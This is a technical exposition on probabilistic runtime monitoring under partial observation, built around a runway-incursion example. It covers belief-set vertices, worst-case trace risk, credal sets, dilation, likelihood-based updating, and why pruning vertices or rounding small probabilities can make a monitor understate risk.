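A *vertex* of a convex belief set is a belief in the set that is not a weighted average of other beliefs in it. An interval has two vertices, and a polygon has one at each corner. A convex belief set usually has infinitely many members, but if it has finitely many vertices $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ and every other member is a weighted average of them, the monitor only needs to store the vertices to represent the whole set.

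This property survives each update. Write any belief in the set as an average of the vertices, $b = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. Any action rule is likewise an average of *deterministic* rules, which choose one definite action in each state. A driver who goes with probability $g$, for instance, mixes "go" with weight $g$ and "wait" with weight $1-g$. With several states, the weight $c_d$ of a deterministic rule $d$ is the product, over all states, of the probability that $\rho$ gives to the action chosen by $d$. The masses are linear in the belief and in the rule, so

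$$w = \sum_{i} \sum_{d} \lambda_i\, c_d\; w_{i,d}$$

where $w_{i,d}$ are the masses that result from updating the vertex $v_i$ with the rule $d$. After normalisation, $b'$ is an average of the beliefs that come from these individual updates. Their weights are proportional to $\lambda_i c_d W_{i,d}$, so any update that could not have produced the reading has weight zero.

Every new belief is therefore an average of beliefs that each come from an old vertex and a deterministic rule. There are finitely many such beliefs, and they include all the new vertices. The first belief set has one vertex, so by induction the number of vertices is finite after every trace. Randomised choices still add beliefs to the set, but the monitor never has to try those choices.

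After each observation, the monitor updates every stored vertex with every deterministic rule, discards the impossible results, and removes any candidate that is a weighted average of the others. With two states, it keeps only the smallest and largest values. With more states, it checks whether such weights exist for each candidate by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities.

Removing such a candidate never affects later results. In the runway example, the discarded value 3/4 is a weighted average of 33/38 and 0, with weights 19/22 and 3/22. Whatever the next reading is, any belief the monitor could have obtained from 3/4 will be a weighted average of beliefs obtained from those two values.

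The number of candidates the monitor can remove depends on the number of states. In the three-state version, which tracks whether the vehicle has been on the runway before, the same two readings and the same choices lead to four beliefs.

| First choice | Choice if still Clear | Clear throughout | Clear again | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wait | go | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
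| go | wait | 2/17 | 3/34 | 27/34 |
| go | go | 1/19 | 3/38 | 33/38 |

None of these four candidates is an average of the other three, so the belief set is a four-sided region with all four as vertices, although the probabilities of Runway are the same as before. In a three-state example from Junges and colleagues, five of six candidates are vertices. Each stored vertex can produce as many candidates as the product of the numbers of actions in the individual states, so storage can become a serious problem in larger models.

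Storing a separate probability range for each state would take less memory but lose information. In the table, the probability of Clear again ranges from 0 to 3/34 and that of Runway from 0 to 33/38. These ranges alone would permit a belief with 3/34 on Clear again and 0 on Runway. No scheduler can produce that belief, because Runway is at least nine times as likely as Clear again in every belief in the set.

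### What the belief set leaves out

The belief set is more informative than the set of possible states. The monitor can compute the possible states from the belief set by collecting every state to which some belief gives positive probability. In the two-state runway example, the readings change the belief set even though the set of possible states stays the same.

| Readings | Range for the probability of Runway |
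|---|---|
| "clear" | 0 to 1/4 |
| "clear", "clear" | 0 to 3/10 |
| "runway", "clear" | 0 to 11/26 (about 0.42) |
| "clear", "runway" | 0 to 27/34 (about 0.79) |
| "runway", "runway" | 0 to 33/38 (about 0.87) |

A second "clear" reading raises the upper end from 1/4 to 3/10, because the driver has had another chance to go. The most recent reading affects the beliefs most, since the vehicle may have moved after the earlier one.

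A belief set also assigns no probabilities to the beliefs it contains, so it gives no reason to expect the true value near the middle of the interval rather than near the ends. Assigning those probabilities would require a probability for each scheduler.

The readings provide some evidence about which scheduler is at work, but the belief set does not retain it. A driver who always waits produces two "runway" readings with probability 1/16, while a driver who always goes produces them with probability 19/64, nearly five times as high. Each driver contributes one end of the interval, and the interval does not reflect this difference. After ten "runway" readings in a row, the lower end is still 0, although a driver who always waits would produce that trace less than once in a million.

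*Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) objects in general to normalising each distribution separately, a method it traces to Dempster in 1967, because this discards the totals, which measure how well each distribution predicted the observation. It describes an alternative that leaves the masses unnormalised, which preserves the totals. A monitor could use them to disregard schedulers that make the trace very improbable. Its result would then no longer cover every scheduler, and someone would have to choose the probability threshold.

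### Credal sets

Philosophers and statisticians used sets of probability distributions long before these sets appeared in runtime monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinion. The philosopher Isaac Levi called it a *credal set*, and the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* helped establish the field's name. The usual update conditions each distribution on the observation and drops any distribution that assigned the observation zero probability.

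One of the encyclopedia's examples is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The runway model combines both kinds of uncertainty. The sensor's errors have known probabilities, like drawing a red marble, while the driver's choices have no known probabilities, like drawing a blue or yellow one.

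*An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2012) replaces each transition and sensor distribution in a hidden Markov model with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions. The driver's choice fits this scheme. When the vehicle is Clear, the credal set for its next position contains every distribution that gives Runway a probability between 0 and 1/2. The closely related interval hidden Markov models of Skurka and colleagues place lower and upper bounds on each transition probability.

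De Bock and De Cooman describe two ways to condition a credal set, which differ when the observation has probability zero under some distributions in the set but not others. Suppose a better sensor never outputs "runway" for a Clear vehicle, and its first reading is "runway". The reading would have been impossible if the driver had waited. *Natural extension*, the more cautious method, then allows any probability of Runway from 0 to 1. *Regular extension* leaves out the distributions under which the reading was impossible and conditions the rest, so the probability of Runway is 1. The belief-set update gives the same answer as regular extension, because it requires $W > 0$.

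According to De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) in *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets*, a credal set may express partial ignorance of a single correct model, for instance because measuring all the probabilities would take too many resources. It may also represent an expert's inherently imprecise opinion, with no exact model behind it. A monitor's belief set fits the first interpretation because each of its members comes from a definite scheduler and, if the model is correct, the real driver's behaviour corresponds to one of them.

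Calculations in this field often have aims other than monitoring. De Bock and De Cooman estimate the whole sequence of hidden states, and discard a sequence only if another is more probable under every distribution in the set. In the runway example, all four position sequences pass this test after two "runway" readings, so the method would not narrow down what the vehicle did. Their mathematics is still relevant to a monitor that needs only one number, because a closed convex set of distributions is fully determined by the lowest expected value it gives each function of the state. An algorithm can therefore work with expected values directly, without listing the set's vertices.

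## Trace risk and the worst-case assumption

A pilot who has to decide whether to land needs a warning, or at most one number. The monitor computes that number from the state risks, given by a function $r$ that assigns every state a value of zero or more. Junges and colleagues suggest defining a state's risk as the probability of a crash within the next $H$ steps, or as an expected time, such as the time needed to reach the other side of the runway. Engineers write the definition as a formula in a temporal logic, and a model checker computes its value for each state. The values can exceed 1, since risk usually means the probability of a violation multiplied by its impact, as Skurka and colleagues note.

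Under a single belief $b$, the risk of the trace is the expected state risk, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s)$. The monitor reports the largest such value in the belief set, the *worst-case trace risk*:

$$R_r(\tau) = \max_{b \in \mathcal{B}(\tau)} \sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $R_r(\tau)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The expected risk is linear in the belief, so some vertex always attains the maximum, and a monitor that stores the vertices only has to evaluate the risk at those points.

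For the vehicle beside the runway, let the state risk be 1 in Runway and 0 in Clear, so the expected risk is the probability of Runway. After two "runway" readings, the worst-case monitor reports the top of the belief interval, 33/38 or about 0.87. A monitor built on the assumption that the driver goes half the time reports 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, only the worst-case monitor raises the alarm, solely because the two monitors use different assumptions about the driver.

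A risk about the future also depends on choices the driver has not yet made. Suppose the aircraft touches down one step from now, and the risk is the probability that the vehicle is on the runway at that moment. From Runway, this probability is 3/4. From Clear, it is 1/2 if the driver goes and 0 if the driver waits, so a cautious state risk for Clear is 1/2. The worst-case trace risk becomes 5/38 × 1/2 + 33/38 × 3/4, or about 0.72. Even if the driver has waited so far, the risk is 1/2, because the driver may still go.

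The cruder report described earlier gives the highest state risk among all possible states. It is the numerical counterpart of what Bollig calls a knowledge monitor, which accepts a property as known only if it holds in every possible state. Bollig uses "belief set" for the set of possible states, not for a set of probability distributions. In the runway example, the cruder report is always 1, while the worst-case trace risk after two "clear" readings is 0.3. The two methods agree on the alarm only when the threshold is zero, because the worst-case trace risk is positive exactly when some possible state has a positive risk.

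No airport would accept the threshold of 0.8 used here for illustration. With this runway sensor, however, any threshold below 1/4 would keep the alarm on permanently. In the worst case, the driver entered the runway in the last step with probability 1/2, and one "clear" reading from a sensor that is wrong a quarter of the time lowers that only to 1/4. If the sensor is wrong with probability $e$ in both positions, the worst-case risk after a first "clear" reading is $e$. A threshold of one in a thousand would therefore require a sensor that errs no more than about once in a thousand readings, or a model that limits how suddenly the vehicle can move. No other way of using the same readings would avoid this. This is consistent with *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, which proves that low risk and usefulness conflict when observations cannot separate safe states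 from unsafe ones.

### Why the report should not be too low

The case for the worst-case trace risk is that it never understates the danger. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Some scheduler, combined with the model's initial and transition probabilities, describes what the system really does.
2. The sensor outputs each reading with the probability that the model gives.
3. The sensor's errors depend only on the modelled state, so that, once the path is fixed, one error says nothing about the next.
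4. The state risk of each state is at least as high as the real risk there.

If some scheduler describes the real behaviour, the model gives every path its real probability under that scheduler. If the modelled sensor error probabilities are also correct and the errors are independent, the probability of the trace along a path is the product of the probabilities of the individual readings. Bayes' rule combines these path and trace probabilities into the real distribution over the current state, given the trace. This distribution is in the belief set because a scheduler produces it, so its expected state risk cannot exceed the maximum over the set. If the state risks are not too low, the reported risk is therefore at least the real risk.

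The guarantee covers a probability, not the outcome. The monitor may report a risk of 0.3 after the sensor outputs "clear" twice, even though a vehicle is on the runway. Skurka and colleagues note that the estimate of their *ideal monitor*, the standard against which they judge others, can also be wrong about the risk of the actual situation, because the readings do not determine the state. They require a *cautious* monitor only to report a risk at least as high as the ideal monitor's.

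Over many approaches that produce the same trace, however, engineers can test a consequence of the guarantee. After two "runway" readings, the vehicle should be on the runway in no more than 87% of cases in the long run, even if every approach involves a different driver, because the belief set includes mixtures of drivers. A monitor that always reports 1 would also pass this test. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) makes this point about calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The obvious extension of calibration to sets of probabilities is a very weak requirement, so the paper also requires that no other calibrated rule give smaller sets.

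The premise about behaviour allows for many kinds of driver decisions. Formally, a scheduler receives only the path, but the guarantee also covers a driver who reacts to the sensor's readings. The past readings are fixed for any one trace, so some ordinary scheduler makes the same choices and leads to the same belief. The premise does not allow for errors in the model's numbers. If a driver who goes reaches the runway with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, then two "runway" readings from a driver who always goes mean a probability of 0.9, but the monitor still reports 0.87. The premise also does not allow for anything the modeller left out. The fire truck at LaGuardia had other emergency vehicles close behind it, which a model with a single vehicle cannot represent.

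A monitor can understate the risk whether the model's sensor error rates are too high or too low, so pessimism about the sensor is no protection. Error rates that are too high lead it to understate the risk after alarming readings. For example, if the sensor outputs "runway" for a Clear vehicle one time in ten, but the model assumes one in four, two "runway" readings are stronger evidence than the model implies. With a driver who always goes, the real probability of Runway is then about 0.95, while the monitor reports 0.87. The monitor can also understate the risk after reassuring readings if the assumed error rates are too low. If the sensor actually misses a vehicle on the runway half the time, the real probability after one "clear" reading can be 0.4, while the monitor reports 0.25. Engineers who have estimated the error rates from data need a method that allows for a range of values,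 which a later section describes.

Independence of the errors is probably the premise most often false in practice. Glare, a dirty lens or a neural network that misreads one type of vehicle will produce the same mistake frame after frame. Take a camera that is inverted for the whole approach with probability 1/4, so that every reading is wrong, and otherwise always right. Any single reading is wrong with probability 1/4, exactly as in the model, so a test of individual frames would find nothing amiss. Suppose the driver always goes and the camera outputs "clear" five times. There are two explanations:

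- The camera works and the vehicle failed to reach the runway five times in a row, which has mass 3/4 × (1/2)⁵ = 48/2048.
- The camera is inverted and the vehicle has been on the runway throughout, which has mass 1/4 × 1/2 × (3/4)⁴ = 81/2048.

The real probability of Runway is 81/129, or about 0.63. The monitor treats the five readings as separate pieces of evidence and reports 0.31. After ten "clear" readings, the real probability is 0.93, but the monitor still reports 0.31.

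The remedy is to give the sensor model a memory, as Junges and colleagues do with the two-state sensor in their airport benchmarks. In the example, one state would represent the working camera and the other the inverted one. The worst-case trace risk after five "clear" readings then rises to 0.63, as it should. The modeller must still anticipate the fault and know how often it occurs and how long it lasts.

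The state risks come from the same model as the belief, so an error in a transition probability affects the reported risk twice, through the belief and through the forecast. A vehicle that is faster than modelled is both more likely to be on the runway now and more likely to get there before touchdown. The state risks also depend on the horizon $H$ that the modeller chooses, since a crash at step $H+1$ does not count. They depend on the assumed driver as well, and a forecast that assumes an average driver is inconsistent with a belief set that allows for any driver. In the touchdown example, assuming a driver who goes half the time from now on would lower the risk of Clear from 1/2 to 1/4 and the reported risk from 0.72 to 0.68.

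### Schedulers that see hidden states

Adding the inverted camera to the model lets a scheduler of the combined process base its choices on the sensor's internal state as well as the vehicle's position. The monitor must therefore allow for a driver who goes only when the camera is inverted, although no real driver could know that it is. This makes no difference in the example, because going is the worst choice in either case, but in other models it can raise the reported risk a great deal.

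The problem was familiar in computer security, where schedulers that see everything can defeat protocols that are obviously sound. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) compares two processes that each receive a value, 0 or 1, and accept only one of them, chosen by a fair coin. The first process tosses the coin after the value arrives, and the second tosses it before. The scheduler decides which value to send and can see a coin that has already landed, so the highest probability of acceptance is 1/2 for the first process and 1 for the second. If the coin is private, the order of the toss and the value's arrival should not matter.

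For a monitor, the damage shows most clearly in a model with one hidden coin and one signal. A fair coin lands where the monitor cannot see it. Someone who does see it then chooses a signal, 0 or 1, and the monitor receives the signal. Let $h$ be the probability of sending 1 after heads, and $t$ the probability of sending 1 after tails. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{heads} \mid 1) = \frac{h}{h+t}, \qquad \Pr(\text{heads} \mid 0) = \frac{1-h}{(1-h)+(1-t)}$$

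Before the signal, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2, whatever $h$ and $t$ are. After the monitor receives the signal, whether it is a 0 or a 1, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

Statisticians call this *dilation*. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision and notes that it conflicts with a familiar result for single probability distributions, that free information is always worth having before a final decision. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) shows that a medical test of uncertain accuracy has this effect for every starting probability exactly when its possible accuracies include one that would make the test worthless and one that would not. The signal in the coin model meets this condition, because the sender may or may not ignore the coin ($h = t$ if so). The runway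 sensor does not, because its error rates are known and its readings are always informative. A "clear" reading after the first step narrows the range for Runway from 0–1/2 to 0–1/4.

If heads is the dangerous outcome, the monitor reports a risk of 1 after either signal, so it raises the alarm in every run although the coin lands heads in only half of them. No single scheduler makes heads certain after both signals. Heads is certain after a 1 only if the sender never sends 1 after tails ($t = 0$), and certain after a 0 only if the sender always sends 1 after tails ($t = 1$). For any sender, the probabilities of heads given each signal, weighted by how often that signal occurs, average to 1/2. The monitor overstates the risk because it takes the worst case for each trace separately, and the two worst cases belong to different senders. This cannot happen in the runway example, where the driver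 who always goes is the worst case for every trace.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the oddity through two games against an adversary they call the bookie. In the first game, the bookie chooses a distribution before the signal arrives. In the second, the bookie chooses afterwards and can pick a different distribution for each signal. In their example, someone must predict whether an event of probability 2/3 will happen, after seeing a signal that may depend on the event in any way. When the bookie chooses first, the best plan is to ignore the signal and always predict that the event will happen, which is wrong one third of the time. When the bookie chooses second, the event could have any probability after either signal, and the most cautious response is to toss a coin, with an expected error of one half. Someone who adopts the first plan but recalculates after the signal will abandon it, and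 can foresee doing so.

The conflict disappears under a condition called *rectangularity*. A set of distributions is rectangular if combining the signal frequencies from one distribution in the set, the belief after a 0 from a second and the belief after a 1 from a third always gives a distribution that is also in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that under this condition, every rule that is optimal after the signal is also optimal beforehand. The coin model is not rectangular, because combining "heads for certain after a 0" with "heads for certain after a 1" gives a coin that always lands heads, and the coin is fair.

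Using a worst-case monitor is in effect betting against the bookie who chooses second. This is defensible for a warning about the present landing, because the pilot has received one trace and needs a bound that holds for that trace. The model allows a sender who sends 1 exactly when the coin lands heads, and with that sender a report of 1/2 after a 1 would be badly wrong. Letting schedulers see too much only adds beliefs to the set, so it never makes the reported risk too low. The drawback is false alarms over many landings, and someone designing a go-around policy for a whole airport would do better to compare complete policies before any readings arrive.

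If nobody in the real system can see a random outcome, the modeller can sometimes remove part of the pessimism by drawing that outcome after the choices it should not influence, as in the process that tosses its coin after receiving the value. This does not work for the inverted camera, whose state affects readings from the start. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi instead restrict the scheduler, which selects steps by label and cannot distinguish two steps with the same label. In monitoring, giving the driver a limited view would turn the model into a game between players with different information, and Junges and colleagues observe that automatic techniques for such general games are lacking. They leave the scheduler unrestricted partly because of what can be computed, though an unrestricted scheduler also fairly describes a driver who can see where the vehicle is.

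### Schedulers that fit the trace badly

The worst-case trace risk also treats a scheduler that makes the trace very unlikely the same as one that makes it likely. Economists who study decisions under ambiguity have debated whether to treat the prior distributions in a set this way. The belief-set update corresponds to what they call full Bayesian updating, which conditions every prior in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defined the main alternative, *maximum-likelihood updating*, which conditions only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability.

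This works rather well in the coin model. After a 1, the most likely sender is one who always sends 1. That sender's signal carries no information, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The same happens after a 0, so there is no dilation. After two "runway" readings, the driver who always goes makes the trace most likely, so the report would remain 33/38.

Maximum-likelihood updating is dangerous when the readings are reassuring, because it treats moderate evidence about the driver as certainty. A driver who always waits produces two "clear" readings with probability 9/16, and no other driver does so as often. The rule therefore discards every other driver and reports a risk of zero. But a driver who always goes produces the same readings with probability 15/64, and in that case the vehicle is on the runway with probability 0.3.

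Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes a compromise. If $C$ is the set of priors and $C^*$ the part of it that makes the event most likely, the rule conditions the set

$$C_\alpha = \alpha\, C^* + (1-\alpha)\, C$$

which contains every average of a member of $C^*$ and a member of $C$ with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Full Bayesian updating is the case $\alpha = 0$, and maximum-likelihood updating is $\alpha = 1$. After a single "clear" reading in the runway example, $\alpha = 1/2$ limits the probability of going to at most 1/2, and the report falls from 0.25 to 0.1. Someone would have to choose $\alpha$, and nothing in the model says how. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, also treats both rules as special cases of a more general one, which gives up the beliefs that a person holds with least confidence. Suleymanov (2025) keeps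 a single benchmark prior and uses likelihood to revise it within a set of plausible ones. Both need a further judgement, about confidence or about the benchmark, that the designer of a monitor would have to supply.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends keeping every prior, while admitting that the rule can look extreme because it retains distributions under which the observed event was very improbable. Pires argues that someone cautious enough to judge each option by its worst case would not reject a distribution without being sure it is false. That describes a safety monitor better than it describes most economic agents. A monitor that drops a scheduler because it fits the trace badly will be wrong exactly when an improbable trace has occurred, and improbable traces will occur over enough landings.

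Likelihood has nevertheless proved useful in runtime monitoring. Esparza and Fischer use it to monitor an unknown Markov chain of unknown size, given only a lower bound on its transition probabilities. The monitor observes the states directly. It builds the chain that makes the trace most likely, which contains only the states and transitions seen so far. Each transition's probability is its share of the observed transitions out of that state. If state a has led to itself three times and to b twice, the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. They prove that in this chain a continuation of the trace satisfies the requirement with probability 0 or 1, which determines the verdict. The monitor also outputs a confidence, a lower bound on how many times more likely the trace is under this chain than under any chain with the opposite verdict. The verdict is eventually correct, and the confidence then grows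 without limit.

Esparza and Fischer avoid putting a probability distribution over the possible chains because, they argue, engineers design systems rather than draw them at random. Junges and colleagues similarly assign no probabilities to the driver's choices. But the chain that Esparza and Fischer monitor never changes, so every new transition is evidence about it, whereas a driver can change their mind.

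A driver who has gone at every opportunity is less than a hundredth as likely to produce ten "clear" readings in a row as one who has always waited, so a monitor could reasonably discard that possibility. But if the monitor discards only schedulers that are less than a tenth as likely to produce the readings as the best scheduler, it must keep a driver who waited six times and then went four times, who is about a sixth as likely. That driver's probability of being on the runway is 0.31, the same to two decimal places as the worst case over all schedulers.

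## Why the number of beliefs can grow exponentially

The worst-case trace risk is easy to find from the vertices of the belief set, but there can be a great many of them. Each update applies every deterministic action rule to every stored belief. If $|\mathrm{Act}(s)|$ is the number of actions in state $s$, one belief can have up to

$$\prod_{s} |\mathrm{Act}(s)|$$

successors, a number that Junges and colleagues call prohibitively large. Only the states in the belief's support count, meaning those with positive probability, because a choice in a state that the system cannot be in changes nothing.

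For the vehicle beside the runway, the product is only 2 × 1 = 2. In the landing example, a state can have four actions, because the aircraft may or may not make progress and the vehicle may or may not receive a command to wait. A belief spread over ten such states can have 4¹⁰ successors, more than a million, after one reading.

The number of beliefs multiplies again with each reading. In the runway example, a monitor that never discarded a belief would hold two after the first reading, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth. The belief set is still an interval at that point, so the monitor would need only the two beliefs at its endpoints.

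### Removing beliefs inside the convex hull

A candidate $c$ is redundant if it lies in the *convex hull* of the other candidates $v_1, \ldots, v_k$, the set of all their weighted averages. There are then weights $\lambda_i$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i v_i = c, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The implementation by Junges and colleagues uses Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to find and remove such candidates.

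Standard convex-hull programs such as Quickhull are not a direct fit for this job because they also compute the flat faces that bound the hull. The monitor does not need these faces, and there can be far more of them than vertices. Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler (2017), in *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes*, give the example of the cross-polytope, which generalises the octahedron to $d$ dimensions. It has $2d$ vertices and $2^d$ faces of the highest dimension, so in 20 dimensions a program would compute over a million faces to describe 40 points.

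The method is still available in the model checker Storm, on which Junges and colleagues built their implementation. Storm's belief tracker has functions that return the number of stored beliefs, apply the reduction and check for a time-out. Another function returns the "dimension" of the belief set, which is the number of states the system could currently be in.

This dimension affects the cost more than the size of the model does. Suppose engineers add 1,000 aircraft positions to the runway model and the monitor observes the position exactly. The model then has 2,000 states, but only two are possible at any moment, so the belief set remains an interval with at most two vertices. With three possible states, the belief set can be a polygon with any number of vertices. In the experiments of Junges and colleagues, forward filtering, which updates the stored beliefs after every observation,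 finished 1 of 50 traces on a benchmark with 2,161 states and all 50 on another with 377,101 states.

### A model with 41 states and a million vertices

Removing redundant beliefs helps only if most beliefs are redundant. Junges and colleagues construct a family of models in which exponentially many beliefs are not redundant. The model $\mathcal{M}_n$ has a start state $s_0$ and $n$ components, each with a "high" state $h_i$ and a "low" state $l_i$, so it has $2n+1$ states. For example, the model could describe a single vehicle on one of $n$ side roads, where $h_i$ is the position on road $i$ close to the runway and $l_i$ is the position further away. The sensor always outputs the same reading, A, so it reveals nothing about the vehicle's position.

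1. At the first reading, the vehicle is in $s_0$ and there is one belief.
2. Chance then moves the vehicle to one of the $2n$ positions, each with probability $1/(2n)$. The driver has had no choice yet, so there is still only one belief after the second reading.
3. The driver now either stays or switches to the other position on the same road. A driver who stays when high and switches when low is certain to end up high. On road $i$, this puts the whole probability of $1/n$ on $h_i$. The opposite choices put it all on $l_i$.

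The driver may follow a different rule on each road. For three roads, the string 100 can stand for the belief that gives probability 1/3 to each of $h_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$. There are eight such strings, and each stands for a vertex of the set of beliefs. Suppose the belief 100 were a weighted average of other beliefs in the set. It gives probability zero to $l_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, so those beliefs would too. But every belief in the set gives each road a total probability of 1/3, so each of them would equal 100, which contradicts the assumption that they differ from it.

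The belief set therefore has $2^n$ vertices after the third reading and after every longer trace. The number of candidates is larger, because each of the $2n$ positions offers two actions, which gives $4^n$ deterministic rules at the third reading. These rules produce only $3^n$ different beliefs, because each road can end up entirely high, entirely low or evenly divided.

| Roads | States | Action rules at the third reading | Different beliefs | Vertices |
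|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 |

A monitor could reduce the number of candidates, for example by adding the contributions of the positions one at a time and removing redundant points after each addition. With 20 roads, it would then never handle more than about two million points at once, but it would still have to store the 1,048,576 vertices. With 40 roads, there would be about 1.1 trillion vertices.

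Inequalities describe this belief set far more compactly. The set is an $n$-dimensional cube, defined by $h_i \ge 0$, $l_i \ge 0$ and $h_i + l_i = 1/n$ for each road, where $h_i$ and $l_i$ now stand for the probabilities of those positions. For 20 roads, this takes 40 inequalities and 20 equations. Henk and colleagues explain that taking the product of two shapes multiplies their numbers of vertices but only adds their numbers of bounding faces.

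The monitor can also compute the worst-case risk easily from this description, by picking the riskier position on each road and averaging the 20 risks. So storing the vertices can be infeasible even when the worst-case risk is easy to compute.

Junges and colleagues raise the possibility of storing constraints instead of vertices, but leave open whether a monitor could construct and update them efficiently at every step. There is reason to doubt it, because an update before normalisation is a linear map applied to the possible combinations of a belief and an action rule. The image of a shape under such a map is easy to find from its vertices but much harder to find from its inequality constraints, although these constraints make it much easier to cut the shape with a plane.

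### Dropping vertices when the state risk is unknown

If the state risk is not known in advance, a monitor cannot save memory by storing only the vertices that could affect the warning, because each vertex is the only worst case for some state risk.

A belief set with finitely many vertices is a polytope, so at each vertex some flat surface touches the set only at that point. This surface corresponds to a linear function of the belief, $\sum_s c(s)\,b(s)$, which is larger at that vertex than anywhere else in the set. Some of the numbers $c(s)$ may be negative, which state risks cannot be, but adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative. Because the probabilities in a belief add up to 1, this raises the expected value by the same constant everywhere and leaves the maximum at the same vertex.

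The three-state version of the runway example, which tracks whether a Clear vehicle has been on the runway before, had four vertices after two "runway" readings. Each vertex is the worst case for some choice of state risk.

| Driver's two choices | Risk of Clear throughout | Risk of Clear again | Risk of Runway | Expected risk at this vertex | Highest at any other vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
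| wait, wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| wait, go | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| go, wait | 0 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
| go, go | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.868 | 0.794 |

The risks in the second row are plausible if a vehicle that has crossed the runway has no reason to come back, while one that has not crossed yet may still cross. With these risks, a monitor that kept only the belief with the highest probability of Runway would report 0.904 instead of 0.917.

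Junges and colleagues state the same result, which is correct, but in their proof sketch they choose the state risk differently, giving a higher risk to any state with a higher probability in the chosen vertex. This choice fails for some vertices, as an example from the same paper shows. In a model with five states, $s_0$ to $s_4$, the belief set after two readings has two vertices. One puts all the probability on $s_1$, and the other puts 3/4 on $s_1$ and 1/4 on $s_3$. If we follow the sketch to single out the second vertex, $s_1$ gets a higher risk than $s_3$, so the first vertex has the higher expected risk. Giving $s_3$ a risk of 1 and $s_1$ a risk of 0 does single out the second vertex, which then has an expected risk of 1/4, compared with 0 for the first.

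### Dropping vertices when the state risk is known

In most applications engineers fix the state risk before deployment, so the monitor could try to keep only the vertices that look dangerous. Junges and colleagues prove that this may not reduce their number enough either, because a belief with a low risk now can become the one with the highest risk later. Their proof extends the model $\mathcal{M}_n$ with choices that lead to a final state. A variant in which these extra moves are random is easy to check by hand.

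At each step, with probability 1/2, the vehicle moves as before and the sensor outputs A. Otherwise, the driver's choice has no effect and the sensor outputs one of $2n$ signals, $H_1, \ldots, H_n$ and $L_1, \ldots, L_n$, all equally likely. When the signal is $H_i$, a vehicle at $h_i$ enters the runway and stays there, a vehicle at $l_i$ leaves the airport for good, and a vehicle anywhere else does not move. The signal $L_i$ has the same effects with $h_i$ and $l_i$ swapped. Formally, each state must also record the latest signal. The state risk is 1 on the runway and 0 everywhere else.

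After three readings of A, all $2^n$ vertices have an expected risk of zero, so there is no obvious reason to keep one over another. Suppose there are three roads and the monitor drops the vertex 100. If the next readings are $H_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$, each signal moves another third of that belief's probability onto the runway, and its expected risk reaches 1. Every other vertex differs from 100 on at least one road and reaches at most 2/3. The signals are equally likely in every position, so observing them does not change these figures. The monitor therefore reports a risk of 2/3 when the worst case is 1.

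Junges and colleagues suggest reading the theorem as a game. The monitor moves first by dropping some vertices, and the environment replies with a trace that leads the monitor to underestimate the risk. In the variant, that trace spells out one of the missing strings. This can happen without a real adversary, since the trace only has to be possible.

With 20 roads, losing one vertex lowers the report by at most 0.05, but saving memory requires dropping most of the vertices. Suppose the monitor keeps any 100 of the 1,048,576 vertices. Each stored string has 6,196 strings within four places of it, including itself, so at most 619,600 strings are that close to any of the 100. Some other string therefore differs from all of them in at least five places, and on the trace corresponding to that string, the monitor reports 0.75 or less when the worst case is 1.

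The theorem does not establish how often such traces occur. In the variant, that exact series of 20 signals is extremely unlikely. One more reading of A before the first signal would also let the monitor recover all the vertices from a single stored one, because the driver can then switch on any road. Dropping vertices might rarely do harm in a model like this, but the monitor would lose the guarantee that its report is never too low.

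### Rounding small probabilities to zero

Another way to save work is to simplify each belief without reducing the number of beliefs. Setting very small probabilities to zero would shrink the supports and so reduce the number of action rules to try. Junges and colleagues use their five-state model to show why this is unsafe.

In that model, states $s_2$ and $s_4$ always produce $z_1$, and the other three always produce $z_0$. After the readings $z_0$ and $z_0$, one of the two vertices gives $s_3$ a probability of 1/4. Suppose the monitor treats this probability as negligible and sets it to zero. Both vertices then assign probability 1 to $s_1$. If the next reading is $z_1$, the monitor rejects the trace as impossible, because the system cannot get from $s_1$ to a state that produces $z_1$ in one step. But the system was in $s_3$, and it is now in $s_2$ or $s_4$ with probability 1/2 each.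 If $s_4$ has a state risk of 100, the real risk is at least 50, and the monitor has no belief left from which to compute it. State risks can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit.

A smaller cut-off would not remove the problem, because normalisation can make a state's tiny probability large when the next reading is much more likely in that state than in the others. For example, a state with probability 0.001 rises to about 1/2 after a reading that is 1,000 times as likely there as in the other states. Such readings matter most to a safety monitor because they reveal that something improbable has happened.

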